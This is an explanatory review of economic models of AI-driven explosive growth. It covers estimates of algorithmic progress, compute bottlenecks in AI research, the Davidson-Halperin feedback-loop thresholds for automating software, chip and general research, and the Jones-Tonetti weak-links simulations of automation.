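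Simple comparisons still suggest fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies progress by a factor of two to five a year.

It is less clear that researchers achieved this progress by inventing algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, even though they were released almost six years apart and tenfold progress a year would mean a millionfold gain over that period. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on training material.

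Distillation shows how large such gains can be. A small model learns from the answers of a larger one, and in an early example it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone must train the larger model first, so distillation helps those catching up more than those at the frontier. An estimate that includes distilled models can therefore overstate how fast AI researchers could push the frontier forward. Ho is not convinced that data explain everything, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

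If Millidge is right, automating research also means automating data production. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of web text gave a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the exercises models practise on in post-training, because AI systems could help design them.

### Gains that depend on scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues added another reason for caution in 2025 when they found that the same invention can save more computing in larger training runs. They trained older and newer kinds of language model with different amounts of computing and measured the savings. Epoch AI reports that replacing an LSTM, an older kind of network, with a modern transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large.

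The total gain is more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to the largest models of recent years. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The other inventions that Gundlach and colleagues studied added little. Much of the measured progress may therefore reflect companies building bigger computers, which increased the gains from old ideas, rather than a steady supply of new ones.

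The extrapolation is long, because the experiments used at most a hundred-thousandth as much computation as those large models. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his essay even though training runs hardly grew, which is hard to explain by the dependence on scale.

The next table shows what each speed of progress would imply for r, with the growth in OpenAI's inputs as above.

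| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.0 |

The table combines figures from different years and different stages of training, so no single row is reliable. Taken together, the rows show that uncertainty about the speed of progress is enough that r could be above or below 1.

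The first row may be the most relevant to research on a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T stops at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, even if automated researchers raise A to a million, because the better algorithms need more computing than is available.

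However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university groups already do. The past record cannot show how many such algorithms there are.

### Computing power as a research input

The equations so far include only thinking as an input to research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson examined how the growth of ideas changes when capital contributes more to research. This matters particularly for AI. Capital accounts for about a third of research spending in general, but Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth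 of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never reached a product.

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing is 1, effective research is proportional to K^(2/3)·S^(1/3), where K is the computing available for experiments and S is the number of AI researchers. When K is fixed, doubling S raises effective research by only 26%. Progress is then self-sustaining only if r/3 > 1, or r > 3. Ho and Whitfill point out that all of their estimates fall below this threshold. With the inputs used in the table, r would exceed 3 only if efficiency rose more than about 30-fold a year, which is within Ho's 80% range but far above his best guess.

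### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Setting σ to 1 is only a convenient assumption. Researchers might need fewer experiments if they thought more carefully, which would make the two inputs substitutes. Or they might have to test every idea on a large model, however clever the idea, which would make the inputs complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for explosive growth on a fixed stock of computers depends on σ.

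| σ between researchers and computing | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (share of researchers in spending) > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

They find the last condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. To estimate σ, they assumed that companies do research as cheaply as possible, and measured how much more computing per researcher the companies bought as computing got cheaper relative to salaries.

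In the first version, the input is computing itself. Its price fell steeply relative to salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is what happens when two inputs are substitutes. The estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the best current models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the best models need 1,000 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. In the data, such experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies spent a growing share on them, which suggests that companies could not do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

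The two versions therefore use the same facts and differ only in what counts as an experiment. There is some evidence against the first version, because if raw computing were the right input, accounting for the size of the best models should not have changed the result. The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

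The second version has a more basic problem. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it is always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their staff figures also include people who do no research.

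Even if σ is below 1, better software could loosen the bottleneck. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and perhaps twice as many experiments. If both inputs double, it no longer matters how well one replaces the other, and the condition is again r > 1. Forethought makes a similar argument and notes that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments. But if a useful experiment must use as much computing power as the largest training runs, a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed number of experiments, even as software improves. A central question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is therefore whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones.

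A bottleneck can also allow a large acceleration. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold when σ is 0.83. The standard formula gives roughly this limit if computing accounts for half of research spending, and about 8-fold if it accounts for two thirds, as at OpenAI.

### An experiment that could settle it

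These possibilities are hard to separate using historical data, because companies hired researchers, bought computers and built larger models at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues also propose randomly varying the amount of research labour. If more labour speeds up progress even when computing is fixed, the two are substitutes to some degree.

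The differences in labour would have to be large. The following table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing, if computing accounts for two thirds of spending and λ is 1.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 20 times |

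Doubling the labour gives nearly the same result whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58, and random variation in research results would hide the difference. With 100 times the labour, the difference is large. No laboratory could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour mainly because it is cheaper. However, today's agents may run out of good ideas before they run out of computing power, which would look like a low σ.

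The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both. The figures in the table imply that these estimates would have to be accurate to within a few percent to show whether σ is above or below 1.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes to see whether algorithms found on small models still help on large ones. Ho and Whitfill note that testing this at the frontier takes as much computing power as training a frontier model, which only a few companies can afford.

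## A calibrated model of software, chips and general research

The estimates for software hold the stock of computers fixed. But AI systems that can do software research could also help design chips, do other research and produce goods, and some of the extra output would pay for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, combines these feedbacks in one model. With the values they choose for the returns to research, growth explodes once AI does 13% of the work that people now do in every sector. The 13% figure requires σ to be 1, and the requirement for explosive growth is much stricter if tasks are complements.

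### Technologies that improve one another

Davidson and Halperin begin with a single technology, whose level is A. With a fixed research staff, its growth rate is proportional to 1/A^β, so growth accelerates only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find.

Two technologies can explode together even if neither could alone. Suppose that better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip design. If A is the level of software and B the level of chips,

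growth of A ∝ B^u / A^β₁

growth of B ∝ A^v / B^β₂

The exponents u and v measure the spillovers from one technology to the other. If software gets 1% better, chips eventually get v/β₂ percent better, which makes software another (u/β₁)·(v/β₂) percent better. If u·v > β₁·β₂, this second gain is larger than the first, so growth explodes.

For example, let β be 1 for software and 0.5 for chips. With a fixed research staff, progress in either technology would slow down on its own. But if the spillovers u and v are 0.6 and 1.1, their product (0.66) exceeds the product of the β values (0.5), so the two technologies together grow explosively.

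With more technologies there are many overlapping loops, and multiplying along a single loop no longer gives the answer. The general condition uses a feedback matrix, a square table of how strongly each technology affects progress in every other one. For the two technologies in the example, it looks like this:

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in software rises by | 0% | 0.6% |
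| Yearly progress in chips rises by | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Progress here means the absolute amount research adds in a year, so the effect of each technology's level on its own progress is φ, or 1 − β. Growth accelerates when progress rises by a larger percentage than the level of technology does.

If software gets 6% better and chips 11% better, progress in software rises by 0.6 × 11 = 6.6%, and progress in chips by 1.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 11 = 12.1%. In both cases, progress rises 1.1 times as much as the level. This common multiple is called an eigenvalue of the matrix, and 1.1 is the largest one. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, the spillovers are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth fades unless research labour keeps increasing.

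### How capital and automation close the loop

If people invest a constant share of output, capital's growth rate is proportional to output per unit of capital, A·(L/K)^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. Capital therefore behaves like a technology whose β is 1 − α. Better technology makes capital grow faster, but more capital doesn't improve technology as long as people do all the research, so there is no feedback loop.

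Once automation lets machines do a share f of research tasks, more capital means more research, and the rule for two technologies gives the condition f·r/(1 − α) > 1. Aghion and colleagues found the same condition for an economy with one research sector. Depreciation does not change it, as in the ChatGPT proof that Jones published.

The calibrated version has four sectors: goods (Y), software research (S), hardware or chip research (H), and general research (A), which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. In each sector, AI takes over a share f of the tasks that people do today. The amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar, and the money invested in chips, which grows with output.

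To find the strength of the whole system, suppose that AI labour increases by 1%.

| Sector | First effect | Eventual further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Labour input rises by f_Y% | f_Y% |
| Software research | Research effort rises by f_S% | f_S·r_S% |
| Chip research | Research effort rises by f_H% | f_H·r_H% |
| General research | Research effort rises by f_A% | f_A·r_A/(1 − α)% |

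The rows for goods and general research account for ordinary capital. When labour input rises by 1%, output at first rises by only 1 − α percent. The extra output then allows more investment in buildings and machines, until output has risen by the full 1%. Similarly, a 1% improvement in general technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent.

Because AI labour is a product, the percentage gains add up. Growth explodes if they come to more than the original 1%:

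f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α) > 1

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, states the condition in dollars. Growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

### The thresholds

Davidson and Halperin set r at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, based on the historical record and the software estimates above. Labour receives 60% of income, so 1 − α is 0.6 and the last term of the condition is 0.53·f_A. The table shows the strength of the loop when AI does every task in the sectors listed, and the share of tasks AI must do for the strength to reach 1.

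| Where AI takes over tasks | Strength at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| All sectors except chip research | 2.53 | 39% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Goods production only | 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | impossible |

General research falls short of the threshold even when machines do all of it, because r is so low. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their survey, that automating research alone may not transform growth but automating all production would. In this model, fully automating goods production brings the loop exactly to the threshold, and any further technological progress then makes growth accelerate.

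Chip research contributes most to the result, accounting for two thirds of the loop at the 13% threshold. Davidson and colleagues state in their column that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production, but the condition gives a ratio of five. The ratio between chip research and general research is roughly ten.

Growth rises slowly at first and then steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate of output, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

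### How long an explosion would take

A loop just above the threshold can take many decades to produce a singularity, according to the column. To estimate when one might occur, Davidson and Halperin ran simulations that start from recent trends in AI. Chip performance per dollar initially grows 37% a year. For software, they cite the estimate that efficiency triples each year.

| Automation | Strength of the loop | Time to the singularity |
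|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 15% of tasks everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% of tasks everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |

The paper's main text swaps the last two dates. The order here follows the note to its figure and must be right, because a stronger loop gets there sooner from the same starting point.

The six-year path is the fastest, even though its loop is weaker than the one with 20% automation everywhere, because software already improves quickly. When AI does all the software research and r is 1, better software speeds up research as much as it makes further improvements harder to find, so the growth rate of software is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power λ. If λ is 1 and computing grows 37% a year, the growth rate of software also rises 37% a year. An efficiency gain that starts at threefold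 a year would reach about 1,400-fold a year after six years. This is already a Type I explosion with human researchers doing all the work on chips, and a little automation in the other sectors turns it into a singularity.

These dates are much less certain than the thresholds because they depend on λ, which does not appear in the explosion condition. If λ and β are both 0.5, r is still 1, but the yearly gain after six years would be only 17-fold.

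The dates also depend on how much the economy invests. The simulation uses unrealistic investment rates, and a variant in the paper's appendix reaches the singularity later. Investment rates do not appear in the explosion condition either, so they do not change the thresholds.

Investment in AI chips has recently grown far faster than output. According to Epoch AI data, inflation-adjusted spending rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Another rise by the same factor would bring it to almost $4 trillion a year. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending at this pace unless AI also raises output through the economic feedback loop.

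So far there is little sign of that in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But the loop can also run inside a single company, where better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

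### Whether chip research will stay so productive

The value of 5 for chips comes from the number of transistors per chip between 1971 and 2014. The next table shows how the results change if the returns to chip research are lower and everything else stays the same.

| r for chip research | Threshold with equal automation | Threshold for chip research alone | Strength with all of software research and 5% elsewhere |
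|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 40% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | about 100% | 1.13 |
| 0.32 | 35% | impossible | 1.09 |

If chip research were only as productive as research in the economy as a whole, explosive growth would still be possible, but AI would have to do about a third of all tasks instead of an eighth.

There are several reasons to expect a lower value. The returns in the model should be measured in performance per dollar, which determines how many AI workers a given budget can run. More transistors do not necessarily increase performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that this measure has grown 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%, so the 37% in the simulation is at the low end. Estimating r also requires a figure for the growth of research effort. If the effort behind AI chips has grown 7% a year, as it did for transistors, r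 would be nearly 6. If it has grown 20% a year, r would be about 2, and the threshold for equal automation would be 22%.

Past returns may also not continue. Each doubling of transistor counts required engineers to find another way to shrink silicon circuits, and Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. Going further would then require a different kind of hardware, and nobody has measured its returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem within software. If a program already runs a chip at half its possible speed, researchers can at most double its efficiency, however much earlier work improved it. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts that end once the easy part of a system is close to perfect.

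An earlier essay from Forethought, based on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, was more cautious about chips. It gave about a 65% probability that better chip technology alone would sustain accelerating progress, compared with 50% for software and 80% for chip production. If r is 5, fully automated chip research would be five times as strong as needed to sustain acceleration, so a probability of 65% implies considerable doubt about that value. Chip production presumably got the highest probability because building another factory does not require a new idea.

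Chip research also takes time to affect AI research, because a better design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The simulation spreads such jumps evenly over time. If a new generation takes two years, only three fit into a six-year path. AI could shorten these delays, but the explosion condition leaves them out.

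### When software research is automated first

The last column of the table barely depends on chips. The strength of the loop stays above 1 in every row because r for software is 1, so software research alone brings it to the threshold. Whether growth explodes in this scenario therefore depends on how high software's r really is. With the chess estimate of 0.83, the strength would be 1.16 and growth would still explode. With 0.35, the lowest of the estimates for AI companies, the strength would be 0.68, and AI would have to do about 10% of the tasks in the other sectors, instead of 5%, for growth to explode.

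The scenario also requires that better software makes AI more useful everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable in the rest of the economy. AI systems may get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program faster, while improving little at tasks that need judgement or experience.

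If software gains were entirely narrow, the condition would split into two. Software research would be at its threshold of 1 and would speed up as computing grew. The loop through chips, goods and general research would have a strength of only 0.05 × 6.53, or 0.33, so growth in the wider economy would not explode. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones, but they add that a narrow system might discover methods that make AI better at everything, such as ways to learn from far fewer examples.

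The condition also counts only labour as research effort, but software researchers need computers for experiments. Suppose computing accounts for two thirds of the input to software research, as at OpenAI, and σ between researchers and computing is 1. Software research then depends more on how fast the stock of computers grows and less on its own progress. If all software research is automated, AI has to do slightly more than 6% of the tasks elsewhere, so the 5% in the simulation is no longer enough.

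But if AI takes over tasks equally in all sectors, the same change lowers the threshold from 13% to 9%, because more and better chips speed up software research even where people still do the thinking. Leaving out experiments therefore exaggerates what automated software research can do by itself, but understates the value of computing to human researchers. If σ between researchers and computing is below 1, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, experiments become a bottleneck and neither figure holds.

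### What the Cobb-Douglas assumption does

The condition for explosive growth depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, but not on its productivity at those tasks or the strength of bottlenecks. Both of those matter in Benjamin Jones's (2025) research-budget model. Here, AI's productivity does not affect the condition because AI labour grows inside the model, and bottlenecks do not affect it because σ is 1.

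When σ is 1, adding 1% to AI labour always raises total labour input by f%, whether there is one AI worker for every person or a million. This is why a share as small as 13% can be enough. Even if AI workers could do only an eighth of the tasks and people did the rest, an unlimited supply of AI workers would produce unlimited output.

The history of chip design is hard to reconcile with this. Engineers in 1971 drew circuit layouts by hand and checked them by eye. Software now does that work and most of the testing of designs before production, which together probably made up well over a fifth of what chip researchers did at the time. Chip research has also greatly improved the computers that run this software. With r at 5, automating a fifth of the tasks in chip research should have been enough for explosive growth. Instead, transistor counts kept growing at a steady rate, and each doubling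 took more researchers than the one before.

Even if the value of 5 already includes the help that engineers got from computers, someone who had measured r in the 1970s and applied the condition to the automation that followed would have wrongly predicted accelerating growth. Either the problems got harder over time in a way that a constant β does not capture, or the tasks that people still did held back the rest. We would expect the second if σ is below 1.

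Davidson and colleagues call bottlenecks "an important feature of the economics of AI" and describe their result as "a statement about possibility". Simulations by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that give bottlenecks more weight produce much slower growth.

### How fast automation must advance

The paper therefore extends the model to values of σ below 1. The contribution of extra AI labour then depends on how much there already is. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in a sector, σ is 0.5 and there is one AI worker for every person. An extra 1% of AI labour raises total labour input by 0.5%. If there are 100 AI workers per person and AI still does half of the tasks, an extra 1% raises total labour input by only 0.01%, because the human tasks take up nearly all the time.

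AI's contribution stays constant only if AI also takes over more tasks. In the formula for effective research, the relative weight of AI and human labour depends on 1 − f, the share of tasks that people still do, multiplied by the ratio of AI to human labour raised to the power 1 − σ. For the weight to stay the same, the human share has to shrink at least 1 − σ times as fast as the ratio grows. If σ is 0.5, the human share has to halve whenever the ratio quadruples.

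This changes the meaning of the 13% threshold. AI's contribution to labour input has to stay above 13%, and the next table shows the share of tasks that must be automated to achieve this if all sectors automate equally.

| AI workers per person | σ = 1 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | 44% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 71% | 97.5% |
| 1 million | 13% | 89% | 99.7% |

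Even a mild bottleneck (σ = 0.75) raises the required share from modest to demanding once AI workers greatly outnumber people. An explosion needs more AI workers than any number in the table, so the required share approaches 100%.

Recent trends suggest how fast automation would have to proceed. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If software also became three times as efficient at running AI workers each year, AI labour would increase about tenfold a year. With σ at 0.5, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall by a factor of about 3.2 every year, for example from 50% to 16% and then to 5%. The threefold figure is an estimate for training, so the figure for running AI workers could be quite different. If growth accelerated, automation would have to accelerate too.

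Davidson and Halperin conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This is correct, but the pace of automation is itself uncertain, and the model takes it as given. Davidson and colleagues list the automated share as something economists can observe, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that there is no agreed measure of how much of AI research is automated. Counting automated tasks is also a poor guide when σ is below 1, because automating the last few per cent of tasks matters far more than automating the first half.

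If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth cannot explode, however fast the other tasks are automated, but the ceiling can still be very high. With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, unlimited AI labour would make a given research staff 100 times as effective.

If r for chips stayed at 5, such a large increase would eventually make them ten billion times as good as they are now. Silicon chips are very unlikely to improve that much, so chip research would probably reach physical limits before it ran out of tasks that AI could do.

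## Simulations that give weight to bottlenecks

Davidson and Halperin choose an automated share of tasks and work out its consequences. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* how fast machines took over tasks in the past, then simulate a future in which automation speeds up as machines improve. Tasks are strong complements in their model (σ = 0.3). If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in US income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060.

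These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. The figures had already changed since January. The National Bureau of Economic Research published another version by Jones and Tonetti on 23 November.

### Separating machines from people

In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in that of Aghion and colleagues, every good requires many tasks. Each task has two productivities, one for machines and one for people, which can grow at different rates. Firms use machines or people for each task, depending on which is cheaper.

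This makes the moment of automation surprisingly unimportant. Suppose that a checkout machine becomes just cheap enough to replace a cashier. On that day the shop's costs are the same either way, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine gets better every year and the cashier hardly does. Growth in total factor productivity is then

b + s·(m − h)

Here m is the yearly rate at which machines improve at their tasks, h is the rate at which people improve at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. The baseline b is h plus everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources.

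In US private business, productivity grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 and s averaged 35%. To find b, Jones and Tonetti start from output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew 2.3% a year. They then subtract the contribution from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. The earlier formula gives this as q/(1 − σ), where q is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With q at 1.7%, the contribution is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year, which leaves b at about −0.1%. All of the productivity growth must therefore come from machines improving faster than people, by about 3.6 percentage points a year.

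The low value for people is plausible because the official productivity figures already exclude gains from longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950.

### Which tasks machines took over, and when

The calculation requires an assumption about which tasks are automated first. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over at any time use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations, so calculations took a lot of labour, and they were also easy to mechanise.

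It also needs the date when each task was automated. No statistical office records this, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. On average, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

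In January, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are but not whether they are right. One of their prompts suggests "management of the factory" as a possible task, and it is hard to see what source could show the percentage of that task that was automated in 1957.

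The next table shows how much the results depend on these inputs. Its second row refers to a later calculation of how much productivity growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950.

| US private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (percentage points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost without new automation | 57% | 87% | 134% | under 4% |

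The March draft leaves the last cell blank, but its formula implies a figure below 4%. All of these values are lower bounds if the assumption about the order of automation holds. If the newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average human task, the calculation would change as if the rate of automation were halved, and the machines' lead would nearly vanish. The result therefore holds over a wide range of σ but depends on the history of automation being roughly right.

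### Stopping automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti get the 87% figure by imagining that machines kept improving at their historical speed but took over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks. As their output became cheap, capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

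The 87% of growth credited to automation includes every improvement made to a machine after it took over a task that people did in 1950. This is broader than the ordinary sense of growth caused by automation. Jones and Tonetti point out that the contribution is zero by a stricter definition, which counts only the moment when a task switches from people to machines. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved the machines just as quickly without new uses for them, which seems unlikely.

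The main result has also changed considerably. In January, it was that essentially all productivity growth since 1950 depended on automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Infinite software

In a talk in May, Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, used the same model to ask what would happen if software suddenly became infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and his answer is that the country would be only about 2% richer. If s is the share of GDP that goes to the improved tasks, output rises by a factor of

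(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The 2% gain is for σ = 0.5. It falls to 0.9% at σ = 0.3 and rises to 6% at σ = 0.75. If σ were 1, output would be infinite.

The calculation holds almost everything else fixed. It assumes that programmers stay idle once software costs nothing. If they and their equipment moved to other work, the gain would be about 4% with σ at 0.5. It also assumes that research does not speed up and that nobody invests the extra income. Most importantly, it assumes that software does only the tasks it already does. If AI writes software that keeps a company's accounts or drives its lorries, it is automating new tasks, and the current 2% share can't be used to estimate what that would be worth.

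Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger change, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all human work, which they treat as the cognitive half. That work accounts for about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

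### How weak the weakest link is

These results would be very different with a higher σ, so the choice of 0.3 needs evidence. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate more tasks. The published estimates include both responses, but σ includes only the first, so it should be lower than the estimates.

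Their second piece of evidence is the income that owners of computers receive. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in private business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant loses income share, as long as it does the same tasks. But the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. The model can explain this if computers were taking over new tasks quickly then. We cannot separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of abundance using the income share alone.

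Later versions seem to make the links weaker still. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, describes a version in which σ is 0.2. Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026), published the day after the November version appeared, quotes a result from the paper. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The standard formula gives this loss when σ is 0.2, but a loss of 39% when σ is 0.3.

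A 68% loss may be realistic for a sudden failure of the power grid, but it is much less plausible for an average 1% of the economy, even before anyone has had time to adjust. Over decades of gradual change, firms can redesign products to need less of a scarce task, so a σ of 0.2 may be too low for forecasting long-run growth.

### Automating goods and research together

In the forward model, people spend a fixed share of output on research. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so whatever automates production also automates research. λ is 1, and β is 3, which is close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. A 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks, but it makes machines about 4% better in the scenario based on all private business and about 10% better in the one based on computers.

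Automation increases as machines improve and wages rise, because machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks. Growing output also funds more research, which improves the machines further. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel.

As in the earlier models, multiplying the effects around the loop gives its strength. An extra 1% of ideas eventually raises output by

0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13 ≈ 2.9%

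The first number is the improvement in people, and 4.13 is the improvement in machines. The 0.57 is the long-run ratio of capital's income to labour's, which accounts for the extra machines that higher output pays for. Since r is a third, 2.9% more research spending eventually yields about 0.95% more ideas. The loop strength is therefore 0.95, just too weak for explosive growth. Replacing 4.13 with 9.96, the value for computers, raises the loop strength to 2.06.

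The long-run growth rate is the loop strength times population growth, divided by one minus the loop strength. With population growing 1% a year, a loop strength of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year, far above ordinary rates. A strength of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above 1 would give explosive growth. ChatGPT's dates for automation are too rough for the data to distinguish between these outcomes. In the January draft, the same scenario had a loop strength above 1.

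The exact value matters much less over the next few decades. In the January simulation, income in 2060 was 19% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the March simulation, where the outcome was no longer explosive, it was 13% higher.

### Why growth accelerates slowly

The calibration explains most of the slow start. In 2020, output grows 3% a year, including population growth, so research spending also grows 3%. The stock of ideas grows 1% a year, and with β at 3 this makes further ideas 3% harder to find each year. These effects cancel, so the growth rate of ideas starts out constant. It rises only once automation has raised the growth of output. Automation begins at its historical pace of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year.

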